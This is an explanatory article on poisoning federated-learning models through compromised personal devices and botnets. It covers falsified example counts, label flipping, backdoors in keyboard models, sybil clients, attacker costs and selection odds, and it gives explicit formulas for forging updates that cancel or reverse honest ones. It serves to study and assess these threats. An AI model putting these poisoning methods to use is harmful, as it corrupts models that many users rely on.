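# Poisoning shared machine-learning models through compromised personal devices

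## How do personal devices train a shared model, and where can they falsify it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held on many separate devices, without first copying the data to a central computer. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), written at Google, introduced the name and the basic procedure. The method was intended for tasks such as predicting the next word typed on a phone's keyboard or which photos the owner will look at again. The data for such tasks are private and differ from what is on the public web. They also already include the right answers, since the word someone types next is the word the model should have predicted.

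The shared model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps so that the model's predictions match the data better. Ordinarily, all of this happens in a data centre, where engineers can look at the data. In federated learning, each participating device, or client, calculates a change to the parameters from its own data and sends only this change, called an update, to a server that coordinates the training. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that the server cannot look at the data behind an update. Anyone who controls some of the devices, or the data that reach them, can therefore put falsehoods into a model that other people rely on.

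### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server picks some of the devices that meet its conditions, such as phones that are charging, idle and on unmetered Wi-Fi. The chosen phones download the current model and a training program. Each phone runs the program on its own data to produce an update. The server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule, then applies the result to the shared model. The next round starts from the updated model with a new selection of devices. For a typical consumer application, the paper gives 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

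McMahan and colleagues called their method federated averaging. Let $w_t$ stand for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the selected clients, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, and $n_k$ for the number of examples on which that client trained. The new model is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \text{where } n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

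The server averages the updates, weighting each by the number of examples used to compute it, and adds the result to the old model. McMahan and colleagues wrote the formula as an average of whole models, which is equivalent because all clients in a round start from the same $w_t$ and the weights add up to one.

Each update is the sum of many small steps. A client goes through its data once or several times, a small batch at a time, and after each batch shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. The server could instead have clients take a single step per round, but phones upload slowly, and the extra work on the device cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. They also tested whether averaging separately trained models works, using pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images.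 The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. Clients in federated averaging also start from the same parameters, because each begins the round with the server's model.

Federated averaging is still the common default. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen federated-learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All fourteen offer federated averaging, and the comparison shows no built-in protection against poisoning for eleven of them.

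### What a false example count can do

In a simple example, four phones with 100 examples each train a model with one parameter. Three phones send the update +1 and the fourth sends -1. Each update has a weight of 100/400, so the average is +0.5 and the parameter goes up.

If the fourth phone claims 900 examples and still sends -1, the total rises to 1,200 and the phone's weight becomes 900/1,200, or three quarters. The average falls to -0.5, so one phone in four has reversed the direction of training. A claim of 300 examples would have stopped training by bringing the average to 0. The phone could also produce an average of -0.5 by keeping its true count of 100 and sending -5 instead of -1.

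A server that limits the length of updates would catch the update of -5 but not the reported count of 900 examples. A limit on the number of examples would do the reverse, and a server that gives all clients the same weight doesn't need the count at all. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that capping the size of each client's dataset works well against falsified data. However, the server cannot count the examples itself, because they never leave the phone.

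The number of phones in a round matters just as much. If 999 honest phones each send +1 and report 100 examples, a single phone that sends -1 and claims 900 examples lowers the average only from +1 to about +0.98. It would have to claim 99,900 examples to bring the average to zero.

### Whose model learns, and from whom

Only some of what a phone learns goes into a shared model. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* describes two separate settings in Gboard, the company's keyboard app. "Personalize for you" improves recognition only for the phone's owner, while "Improve for everyone" helps train the shared models. False data can affect other users through the second setting, but through the first it spoils only the owner's suggestions.

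Some systems keep a personal model on each device but share the settings used to build it. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple adjusted its speech recognition this way, with a personal language model on each device. The devices try out several settings and report how accurate each one was. The server uses the reports to decide which settings to try next, so a false report can affect other users.

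Shared training takes two forms. In cross-device systems, the clients are thousands to billions of consumer devices. In cross-silo systems, they are organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually fewer than a hundred, according to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. An organisation is identifiable, nearly always online and able to take part in every round. In the typical cross-device system, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the server has no identifier with which to call on a particular phone, and each phone will probably take part only once in a given task and may drop out partway. They point out that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but enormously powerful among organisations. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues note that organisations are bound by contract and have professionals maintaining their software, which makes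 a forged update less likely. Personal devices belong to the cross-device form, where the attacker's main difficulty is controlling enough of them.

In both forms the server has to cope with uneven data, which differ systematically from client to client. Technical papers call such data "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues treat this unevenness as a defining feature of the field. One person's phone use is not representative of the population, and some people use an app far more than others. A nurse, a teenager and a speaker of two languages will produce quite different updates without falsifying anything. An unusual update is therefore weak evidence of falsification, and a server that discards unusual updates will also exclude people with uncommon habits.

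### Gboard and Apple's systems today

Google tried out federated learning in Gboard in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). The guarantees rest on differential privacy, a method that uses random noise to limit how much any one person's data can change the result. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that all Gboard production language models trained on user data now combine federated learning with differential privacy, and that Google has replaced the older models that lacked the guarantee. Federated learning is on by default in Gboard, though users can turn it off, and it runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and idle.

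These are small models for tasks such as next-word prediction and swipe typing. Gboard's proofreading feature uses a large language model, which Google does not train on phones. But in work that Xu and Zhang call an early exploration, engineers use small models trained on phones to help decide which artificially generated examples get more weight when fine-tuning the proofreading model. An error that phones introduce into a small model could therefore indirectly affect the large one.

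*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple trained the model that picks an app when someone asks the voice assistant for something, such as music, without naming an app. Apple compared the new model with the old one for two weeks on about 15 million devices. With the new model, the assistant asked users which app they meant 15.6% less often, and the rate of completed tasks rose by 0.07%. Unlike Gboard, Apple's system, as Paulik and colleagues describe it, admits only devices whose owners have opted in to data collection. Apple's (2026) summary of that year's privacy workshop lists federated learning as a topic but describes no deployment.

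Apple states in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* that it does not train the large foundation models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of generative features, on users' private data or interactions. It instead collects statistics from devices, a practice that MacRumors covered in April 2025 in *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence*.

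### From the keyboard to the finished model

An attacker can falsify seven things in such a system: the input, the label, the stored data, the training code, the update, the reported test score and the reported statistic. Apple's system is a convenient example because its engineers have described most of the path from the user to the server.

The input is what the device registers, such as a spoken request, a typed sentence, a photo or the time of day. An attacker can falsify it by typing, speaking or tapping, without altering the software. The label is the answer the model should have given, and on phones it usually comes from what the user does next. Paulik and colleagues give the example of app suggestions. Whenever someone opens an app, the phone can record the circumstances as the input and the app's name as the label. A person who opens the same app over and over produces false labels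 even though the phone is intact. In typed text, each word is the label for the words before it, so the same text supplies both input and label.

The phone keeps these records until a training task uses them. Anyone who can write to that store can alter records or add records of things that never happened. The data store that Paulik and colleagues built can delete records after a set number of days, overwrite the oldest ones once it is full, and keep only a random sample of the interactions. They chose these rules for privacy, but the rules probably also limit how much false data one phone can accumulate, at least when the attacker works through the ordinary interface.

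An attacker can also tamper with the training code. In the system of Ji and colleagues, the server sends a task description, and a plug-in on the phone carries it out in an isolated process. An attacker who can change this program can train on the wrong data, train for too long, or not train at all. Apple tries to keep such devices out through attestation, which is evidence rooted in the hardware or the operating system that a device runs approved software. Attestation doesn't show whether the user typed in good faith, so the input and the label can still be falsified even when it works perfectly.

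The plug-in then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, adds noise, encrypts the result and sends it to the server. An attacker who controls this step has the most freedom, because he can replace the honest update with any numbers he chooses. Encryption protects an update in transit but does not stop a device from sending a false one. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot examine them individually.

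In Apple's app-selection system, the phones send updates and also report how accurate the model was on their own records. Avent and colleagues describe a stage after training when developers compare several candidate models. They sometimes do this by federated evaluation, in which clients test each candidate on their own data and the server combines the scores. False scores can make the developers choose a worse model, even if no update was falsified.

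Finally, a compromised device can falsify the statistics it contributes. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) describe federated analytics, in which Google analyses data that stay on users' devices and passes only the combined results to its engineers. These results often shape a model without being used to train it. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Android's SafetyCore, a service that helps protect users from unwanted content, will use such results to measure how well its detection works, so that developers can adjust the thresholds of its models.

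Apple writes a large set of artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to devices that have opted in. Each device compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports the closest match, with noise added for privacy. Apple can then use the most frequent choices to generate training or test data. If enough devices reported false matches, they could skew the topics of that data without sending any model parameters.

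Some barriers remain between training and public release. Phones in training do not use the unfinished model for live predictions, and Avent and colleagues list manual quality checks, a trial on some of the devices and a gradual release before everyone receives the new version. A model that misbehaves only on rare inputs is more likely to pass these steps than one that has become plainly worse, which may well fail them.

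### Kinds of attack

Researchers sort attacks by method and by aim. In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies the data, and the client's unaltered software correctly computes an update from it. For example, someone might type an invented rumour into a hundred phones, day after day, so that the keyboard learns to suggest it. In model poisoning, the attacker forges the update, which requires control of the client's software. For example, a doctored keyboard app might ignore what the phone's owner types and send prepared numbers to the server. The phone with the 900 examples could belong to either kind. The attacker has poisoned the data if the phone holds 900 invented records, but has forged part of the message if the software only reports that number.

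An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general, so that a keyboard, for example, offers everyone useless suggestions. A backdoor is a behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only on certain inputs, while the model performs normally on the rest. A keyboard with a backdoor might work well but recommend one particular bank whenever someone types "my savings are with". Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The attacker can tie the error to a small mark added to the picture or to something already in it, such as the colour of the car. A backdoor tied to an existing property is called a semantic backdoor, and it can mislead people who know nothing of the attack, because nobody has to alter the picture.

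Either method can serve either aim, and the literature uses the terms inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine" for attacks that others call "untargeted". Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or classes and count backdoors separately. The aims also overlap. Avent and colleagues observe that an attack begins to resemble a backdoor when it ruins the model for everyone except a small group of users. A backdoor tied to a feature that appears in every input amounts to an untargeted attack.

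## How could an attacker control enough devices?

Because the server averages many updates, an attacker's influence depends mainly on the share of clients he controls. Researchers have not settled how large that share could be in practice. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) left open what share one could reasonably assume to be compromised. Experiments have used figures from 0.01% to 50%, so two results that seem to contradict each other may describe attackers who control very different shares of clients.

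### Ways to gain control

An attacker can enter false data through an unmodified app without breaking into any device, by buying phones or paying people to use theirs in a particular way. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) describe Google's production system for Android phones in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*. They mention "content farms", which use uncompromised phones to steer a model, as a possible concern but do not address it. Attestation doesn't prevent this attack, because the phone and its software are genuine.

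An attacker who can falsify a device's training data but not the update it sends has little information about the model he wants to corrupt. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that phones do not use the unfinished model for live predictions, so he cannot learn about it by testing the keyboard's suggestions. He has to prepare his false data in advance and cannot adapt them as training goes on.

An attacker who controls the phones' software is in a much stronger position, because he can forge updates and read the current model whenever the server sends it to one of his phones. He can alter the software on phones he has bought, but he still has to get past the attestation check.

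An attacker could create fake clients, which have no users behind them. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) explains that free emulators let one computer pose as many Android phones, all under the attacker's control. The attacker can forge their updates and see the model whenever the server picks one of them, but has no real user data. Security researchers call such identities "sybils". In one experiment in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), a single honest client held the images of the handwritten digit 1, while two sybils held images of 1 labelled as 7. Every client counted equally, so the two sybils together had twice the influence of the honest client.

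Mozaffari and colleagues believe that nobody can inject large numbers of fake clients into Gboard or Apple's Siri, but that apps built on third-party federated-learning software may be vulnerable. The evidence for the first claim is thin. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test any real system's protection against fake clients. They assume that production systems are adequately protected, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation before it uses federated learning.

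Malware on other people's phones gives the attacker real devices that hold genuine data. How much the attacker can falsify depends on how much of the phone the malware can control. Bonawitz and colleagues warn that malware may access the training data stored on a phone, and recommend that apps encrypt it. Forging updates also requires defeating the operating system's security, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect an attacker to control far fewer devices for model poisoning than for data poisoning.

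Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that malware could make model poisoning practical on a large scale. In most earlier attacks, the compromised devices exchange information to send matching updates. This requires a botnet, a network of infected devices under remote control, which is expensive to run and easier to detect. In the proposed attack, each device forges its own update from what it can see locally.

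This removes the coordination, but the attacker still has to infect the devices. Mouri and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the usual requirement at around 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system of one million. Their method also has each device use the models it received in earlier rounds to work out how far it can distort its update. Kairouz and colleagues expect most phones to take part in a task only once, and a phone that does so receives only one model. Mouri and colleagues' attack on Gboard is hypothetical, and the malware they cite as precedent served other purposes, such as stealing data or sabotaging industrial control systems.

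A compromised app or software component can reach many phones at once because users install it themselves. Shejwalkar and colleagues list this as one way to build a botnet, provided the attacker can use the app to exploit unpatched security holes. They consider an insider at the app's developer a more plausible way to control 10% or more of the devices. But such an insider could probably control the server too, and would then have little need for the phones. Kairouz and colleagues note that whoever controls the server can invent any number of clients or deliberately select devices that are already compromised. Most research on poisoning assumes an honest server, so it doesn't cover this case.

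### The XCPE botnet

A manufacturer can also build access into devices at the factory, so the attacker doesn't have to infect them one by one. Security reports call this a backdoor too, meaning a hidden way into a device rather than a hidden behaviour of a model.

In late October 2026, Google and several partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly television set-top boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*, published on 2 November, attributes the botnet "with high confidence" to Videostrong Technology, a manufacturer whose devices Google had certified. Certification requires a maker to pass compatibility and security tests. Videostrong disguised its code and loaded the malicious part only after the buyer first switched the device on.

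The malware ran with system-level privileges, and if the owner removed it, it reinstalled itself after a restart. Its operators could install apps silently, run commands and capture the screen. They could also inject keystrokes, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), and switch off Android's built-in malware protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*.

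An attacker with this kind of access to a device that takes part in federated learning could carry out both kinds of poisoning. Injected keystrokes would become false training data for a keyboard's model, and system privileges might also let the attacker change the training software. Attestation might not reveal the malware if it is already in the approved firmware, the software that the maker installs before sale.

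However, no source links XCPE to the poisoning of a learning system. Google lists advertising fraud, data theft, installing further malware and using the boxes as residential proxies, which route other people's internet traffic through the owner's connection. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine describe the same kinds of use.

The size of the botnet also overstates what an attacker could do with it. If all 1.3 million devices helped train a model with a billion clients, they would make up 0.13% of those clients. But a television box can take part only if it runs the app that trains the model. Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* cites the security firm Synthient's estimate that only around 500,000 of the devices were active each day, although Synthient also called the 1.3 million total conservative.

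Phones can also come with malware preinstalled. Bitdefender, another security company, found it on thousands of cheap Android phones in October 2026, according to Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026). Thousands of phones would be a tiny share of a billion, but could be a considerable share if the model has only a few hundred thousand users.

Other networks are at least as large as XCPE. Google estimates that NetNut, a residential proxy network, has at least 2 million devices. It also estimates that the action against XCPE cut off criminals' access to at least 10 million more devices, which they had infected by other means. An attacker doesn't need to build such a network, since Videostrong sold access to its boxes. BADBOX 2.0, an earlier botnet of Android devices, was just as flexible. The Hacker News (2025) reported that its operators could have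 instructed infected devices to carry out any attack they developed.

### What control would cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that large attacks are implausible because of their cost. Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean up to 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% of clients (1 million Gboard phones) plausible for data poisoning and 0.01% (100,000 phones) for model poisoning.

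At an estimated price of about $25 per physical device, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, 1 million would cost $25 million, and 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. To poison a model, the attacker would also have to break the security of each phone, avoid detection and perhaps pay engineers to update the code whenever the app or the training task changed. Malware that works without coordination would need these updates too, but they would be hard to deliver because it has no contact with its author.

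Shejwalkar and colleagues derive the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% from surveys and discussions with experts, so the figures are informed judgements rather than measurements. The limits also suit a keyboard with a billion users better than a small app, because an attacker's cost depends on the number of devices, not the percentage. Among a million clients, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500 to buy, and 1% is 10,000 phones, or $250,000. An attacker with a moderate budget could exceed both limits there if he could get past the attestation.

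Mozaffari and colleagues give much lower estimates of $10,000 for 100 compromised clients and $100 for 100 fake clients. They also propose a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, uses their data to generate similar artificial data, and gives it to fake clients. With 3 compromised and 97 fake clients, this attack would cost $300.

All three cost estimates assume that an attacker can rent or buy control of a botnet device for $1 and that 1% of these devices have the app he wants to attack. To get 100 devices that already have the app, he therefore has to buy 10,000. For the hybrid attack, he buys 300 devices, keeps the 3 that have the app, and installs it on 97 of the others.

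Mozaffari and colleagues give no source for the price, but say it could be this low for devices such as traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers. The 1% share of devices with the app is an illustration. If half of the devices had the app, 100 compromised clients would cost $200 instead of $10,000. The price of a fake client is also uncertain. It is based on the price of a botnet device without the app, but an emulator might cost even less.

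The two papers' cost figures are also hard to reconcile. At $25 each, 100 phones would cost an attacker $2,500, a quarter of what Mozaffari and colleagues calculate for 100 compromised botnet devices. New phones hold no genuine user data, but the attacker could install the app on all of them. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a real attack. The ranking is more believable, since creating a fake client should cost less than taking over someone's device wherever the server accepts fake clients.

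In experiments by Mozaffari and colleagues, more expensive attacks did more harm. The researchers trained an image classifier with a limit on the length of updates and let the attacker control 10% of the clients. Fake clients costing $112 reduced accuracy to 52.5%, a hybrid attack costing $300 reduced it to 46.2%, and compromised clients costing $10,000 reduced it to 41.7%. Compared with fake clients, the hybrid attack lowered accuracy by a further 6.3 percentage points and compromised clients by a further 10.8, but compromised clients cost over 30 times as much as the hybrid attack.

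Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone who controls so many phones could earn more from advertising fraud, stolen passwords or ransomware than from poisoning a model. XCPE fits this argument, since its operators and their customers used it for fraud and proxies. But the argument applies to criminals looking for income. Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest that a competitor might want to make a rival's model slightly less accurate, and such an attacker would not compare his costs with the profits from fraud.

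### How often the server picks a compromised device

A compromised device has an effect only in rounds for which the server selects it. Let $p$ be the share of compromised devices among those available and $n$ the number of clients in a round. If the server picks at random from a large population, each pick is honest with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ are honest with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one compromised client is then

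$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each round uses 50 clients and an attacker controls 0.01% of all clients, about 0.5% of rounds, or one in 200, will include at least one compromised client. If the attacker controls 0.1%, this rises to about 4.9%, or one round in 20. Over 10,000 rounds, the attacker would take part in about 50 rounds in the first case and about 490 in the second.

The result depends heavily on how many devices take part in each round. Bonawitz and colleagues typically select a few hundred phones, while Kairouz and colleagues give a figure of up to 5,000 for a consumer application.

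| Share of devices compromised | 50 clients per round | 300 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% of rounds | 3.0% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 26% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that large systems resist poisoning partly because the server picks no compromised client in many rounds. This is true when the server picks 25 to 50 clients per round, as in their experiments, but not when it picks 5,000 and 0.1% of devices are compromised.

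A larger round also dilutes the attacker's contribution with more honest updates. If he controls 0.1% of the devices, a round of 5,000 clients includes 5 of his on average, so his share of the averaged update is no larger than in a smaller round. This dilution protects the model against updates of ordinary length, but if the server doesn't limit their length, a single enormous update can overwhelm thousands of honest ones. In the experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues, a larger round noticeably helped the attacker only when the server had no such limit.

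Selection also limits what an attacker who forges updates can learn, because he receives the current model only when the server picks one of his devices. If the server picks 50 clients per round and he controls 0.01% of the devices, he sees the model about once in 200 rounds and has to guess how it has changed in between.

In practice, selection is not perfectly random, because a phone must be idle, charging and on an unmetered network to be eligible. An attacker can keep his own phones in that state all day. If honest phones were available for six hours a day and his for twenty-four, his share of the available phones would be about four times his share of all phones. An attacker's share can also vary by country. According to Cybernews, XCPE was most common in Malaysia, Mexico and Brazil, so it would have had a larger share of the devices training a model limited to one of those countries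 than of those training a worldwide model.

Chen and colleagues also use random selection to argue that many published attacks are unrealistic. They consider a simulation with 100 clients, of which the server picks 10 per round. They calculate that an attacker would have to compromise at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 of his clients into a round. The exact number is 69, because the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round, but their argument still holds.

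Their second calculation is misleading. They state that an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of 0.001%, since each device has a 10% chance of selection in each round and $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. This is the probability that the server selects one particular device in all five rounds. An attacker with several devices needs only one to be selected in each round, and it can be a different one each time.

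Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% of clients a realistic share for the attacker. If 10 of the 100 clients are compromised, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and the chance that it does so in any particular five consecutive rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. That chance falls to about 1.2% with 5 compromised clients and to 0.001% with one. However, training lasts far longer than five rounds, and an attacker with 10 clients would wait only about 20 rounds on average to complete a first run of five.

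In a system with a billion phones, 1% to 10% of devices would be 10 to 100 million, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible. If an attacker controls their figure of 0.1% of devices and each round uses 50 clients, the probability of having at least one compromised device in each of five given consecutive rounds is less than one in three million. With 5,000 clients per round, the probability is about 97%, but the attacker would supply only about one update in a thousand.

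## How do false data and forged updates make the model worse?

An attacker can make a shared model worse without controlling any of the devices that train it, as long as he can influence what those devices record. If he controls the data on a device, he can also change the labels. If he controls the training software, he can send the server any numbers he likes.

### False data on honest devices

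*Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) points out that an outsider can attack an honest client through any part of its data pipeline that the outsider controls. Someone who can change a sensor's surroundings can change its readings. A keyboard learns from what people type, and people copy, quote and answer what they read online, so someone who posts text online can influence the keyboard's training data. In both cases the software is intact and the owner acts in good faith, so attestation doesn't help.

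*DÏoT* (2018) describes a system whose gateways learn what normal network traffic from smart devices looks like and raise an alarm when traffic is unusual. Its designers assume that new devices are clean and that the first training data therefore contain only legitimate traffic. Later the gateways retrain on newer traffic, and an attacker can send them malicious traffic shaped to look almost normal. If a gateway accepts and trains on this traffic, the shared model can eventually start treating malicious traffic as harmless. The attacker can also teach the model to raise alarms about harmless traffic.

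An uncompromised gateway can discard suspicious records before it trains on them. If the attacker controls the gateway, which is plausible when it is in his own home, only the server can look for signs of poisoning.

Planted content can reach many devices, but it makes up only a small part of what each device learns from. Suppose it reaches 10% of phones and supplies 1% of the training text on each. If all phones hold the same amount of text, the planted content makes up 0.1% of the training data, the same share an attacker would have if he controlled all the data on 0.1% of phones. For a keyboard with a billion users, he would have to reach 100 million people instead of taking over a million phones. A popular meme or news story could plausibly reach that many people, but the attacker cannot control who repeats it, in what words, or whether their phones take part in training.

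Small amounts of planted data can also serve the narrower purpose of creating a backdoor. According to *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021), Nguyen and colleagues gradually built one into an intrusion detector by slipping a little malicious traffic into its training data.

### Flipped labels on compromised devices

An attacker who can change the data stored on a device can use a simple method called label flipping. He leaves the inputs unchanged and gives them wrong labels, for example by marking pictures of cats as dogs.

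The effect on the update follows from the way classifiers learn. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and each training step reduces the gap between these probabilities and the label. In the last layer, every class has a parameter called the bias, which raises or lowers the score of that class for all inputs. For a batch of $n$ examples, the gradient for the biases, which shows how the error changes with them, is

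$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - e_{y_i}),$$

where $p_i$ is the list of probabilities for example $i$, and $e_{y_i}$ is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. Training moves the biases in the opposite direction to $g$.

Suppose the model assigns "circle" a probability of 0.95 for a drawing of a circle. If the label is correct, the entry for "circle" is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and training raises the bias for "circle" slightly. If the attacker has changed the label to "donut", the entry is 0.95 − 0 = 0.95, and training lowers the bias by 19 times as much. In a batch of 100 such circles, five flipped labels cancel the effect of the 95 correct ones. With 50 flipped labels, the change is nine times as large as in an honest batch and lowers the bias instead of raising it.

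A good model has little left to learn from correct data, so honest updates become short late in training, while updates from flipped data stay long. More flipped data also means more batches, so the client takes more steps in the same wrong direction before it sends its update. Shejwalkar and colleagues based their data-poisoning attacks on this observation. They add flipped data to lengthen the update, but stop when the server's filter might reject it.

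However, false labels can produce only certain updates. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of $g$ must be between −1 and 1. The entries also add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one and so do the entries of the label. In an ordinary training step with a learning rate of 0.01, no data can change a bias by more than 0.01 or raise all the biases at once. The limits for other layers depend on the inputs and the rest of the network, but valid inputs have limits too. Pixel brightness, for example, has a maximum. An attacker who forges the update can ignore these limits and write 1,000 in every position. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since training on wrong data produces a wrong model.

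### How many labels does the attacker have to flip?

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that even a small percentage of malicious participants could substantially reduce accuracy, mainly on the classes whose labels they had flipped. Flipping the labels of a single class is strictly a targeted attack, but it uses the same mechanism as random flipping and its results are easier to follow.

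*FedMADE* (2024) tested label flipping on an intrusion detector for networks of smart devices, with 5% to 40% of the devices compromised. With 35% compromised and the server simply averaging the devices' updates, the detector still recognised 94.44% of attack traffic but classified only 23.22% of harmless traffic correctly. It therefore raised false alarms for about three quarters of harmless traffic, which makes it useless in practice. Performance remained stable with *FedMADE*'s proposed aggregation rule. The paper acknowledges that smaller shares of compromised devices are more realistic and includes the larger ones as a severe test.

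In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) found that the share of compromised clients can be a misleading measure. Their simulations, made for a summer school in Paris, started with an image model that already recognised ten kinds of simple drawings with 97.5% accuracy. Ten simulated clients with uneven data then trained only its last layer (12,810 parameters) for 50 rounds. All ten took part in every round, and the server used federated averaging. The malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

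| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled, as a share of all clients' circles | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| All 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Three malicious clients did some damage but five had no effect, because Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the malicious clients at random for each run, and the three happened to hold most of the circles. Averaging gives roughly the model that would fit everyone's data together, so the model tends to learn whichever label most of the circles carry. Even when all ten clients were malicious, overall accuracy fell by only 9.7 percentage points, since circles made up a tenth of the test images.

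Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each simulation setting only once, and with three malicious clients the number of misclassified circles was still rising when training stopped. The first stage of training had used 403 of the 500 test circles, so the model may have been less likely to misclassify them. With FLTrust, a defence that compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data, the model misclassified only 0.8% of circles as donuts in the run with three malicious clients.

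The summer school also included a live session in which participants could draw pictures on their own devices, train the model on them and poison it. Perifanis and Pavlidis predicted from the simulations that one person mislabelling drawings would have little effect while others drew the same class correctly, but that a group relabelling most drawings of a class would make the model mislabel that class within a few rounds. They report no measurements from the session because they could not control how many people took part, which devices they used or how they drew.

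Researchers disagree on whether data poisoning is the more serious threat. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, consider it far more practical than forging updates, which requires more system permissions and which they think the server can detect more easily. Mouri and colleagues consider it too weak to reduce overall accuracy much. Each team argues for the kind of attack it proposes. The two positions are compatible, since the attack that needs less access to a phone may well do less damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in cross-silo systems, even when the server used a plain average.

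### Forging an update when the server takes a plain average

If the server averages $n$ updates with equal weights and doesn't limit their length, an attacker with one client can set the average to any value $v$. He sends

$$\Delta_n = n\,v - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Delta_k ,$$

and the honest updates cancel out. If three phones send +1 and he wants an average of −10, he sends −43, because (3 − 43)/4 = −10. He doesn't need to know the other updates exactly. If he guesses and sends −40, the average is −9.25, which is nearly as bad for the model.

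*Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* describes an attack in which several malicious clients together reverse the average update by multiplying their own updates by a negative factor. If $f$ of $K$ clients are malicious and all clients would otherwise send similar updates, the factor is $-(2K-f)/f$. With 5 malicious clients out of 100, it is −39. The 95 honest clients contribute 95 units in the right direction and the five attackers contribute 195 in the wrong one, so the average is −1 instead of +1. In another attack, the malicious clients cancel out the accumulated model, so that only the most recent honest update remains.

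Forged updates can ruin a shared model even if they are just random numbers. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), Xie, Fang and Gong trained a model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones that sent random numbers multiplied by a million. When the server used a plain average of the updates, the attack raised the share of misread digits from 2.1% to 90.0%, the same as random guessing among ten digits. With norm bounding, which scales down large updates, the share was only 2.7%.

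Shejwalkar and colleagues found that their models still converged at the small shares of compromised devices they consider plausible, though forged updates reduced accuracy. Rounds without any compromised devices can repair some of the damage. For large systems, the researchers reject the conclusion of some earlier research that a model trained by plain averaging cannot converge with even one compromised client.

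### Getting past the server's filter

A server that checks updates forces the attacker to compromise. He wants to move the result as far as possible, but the server will shorten or discard an update that stands out. With $A$ for the aggregation rule, $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_h$ for the honest updates and $\Delta^{*}$ for the forged one that his clients send, his problem is

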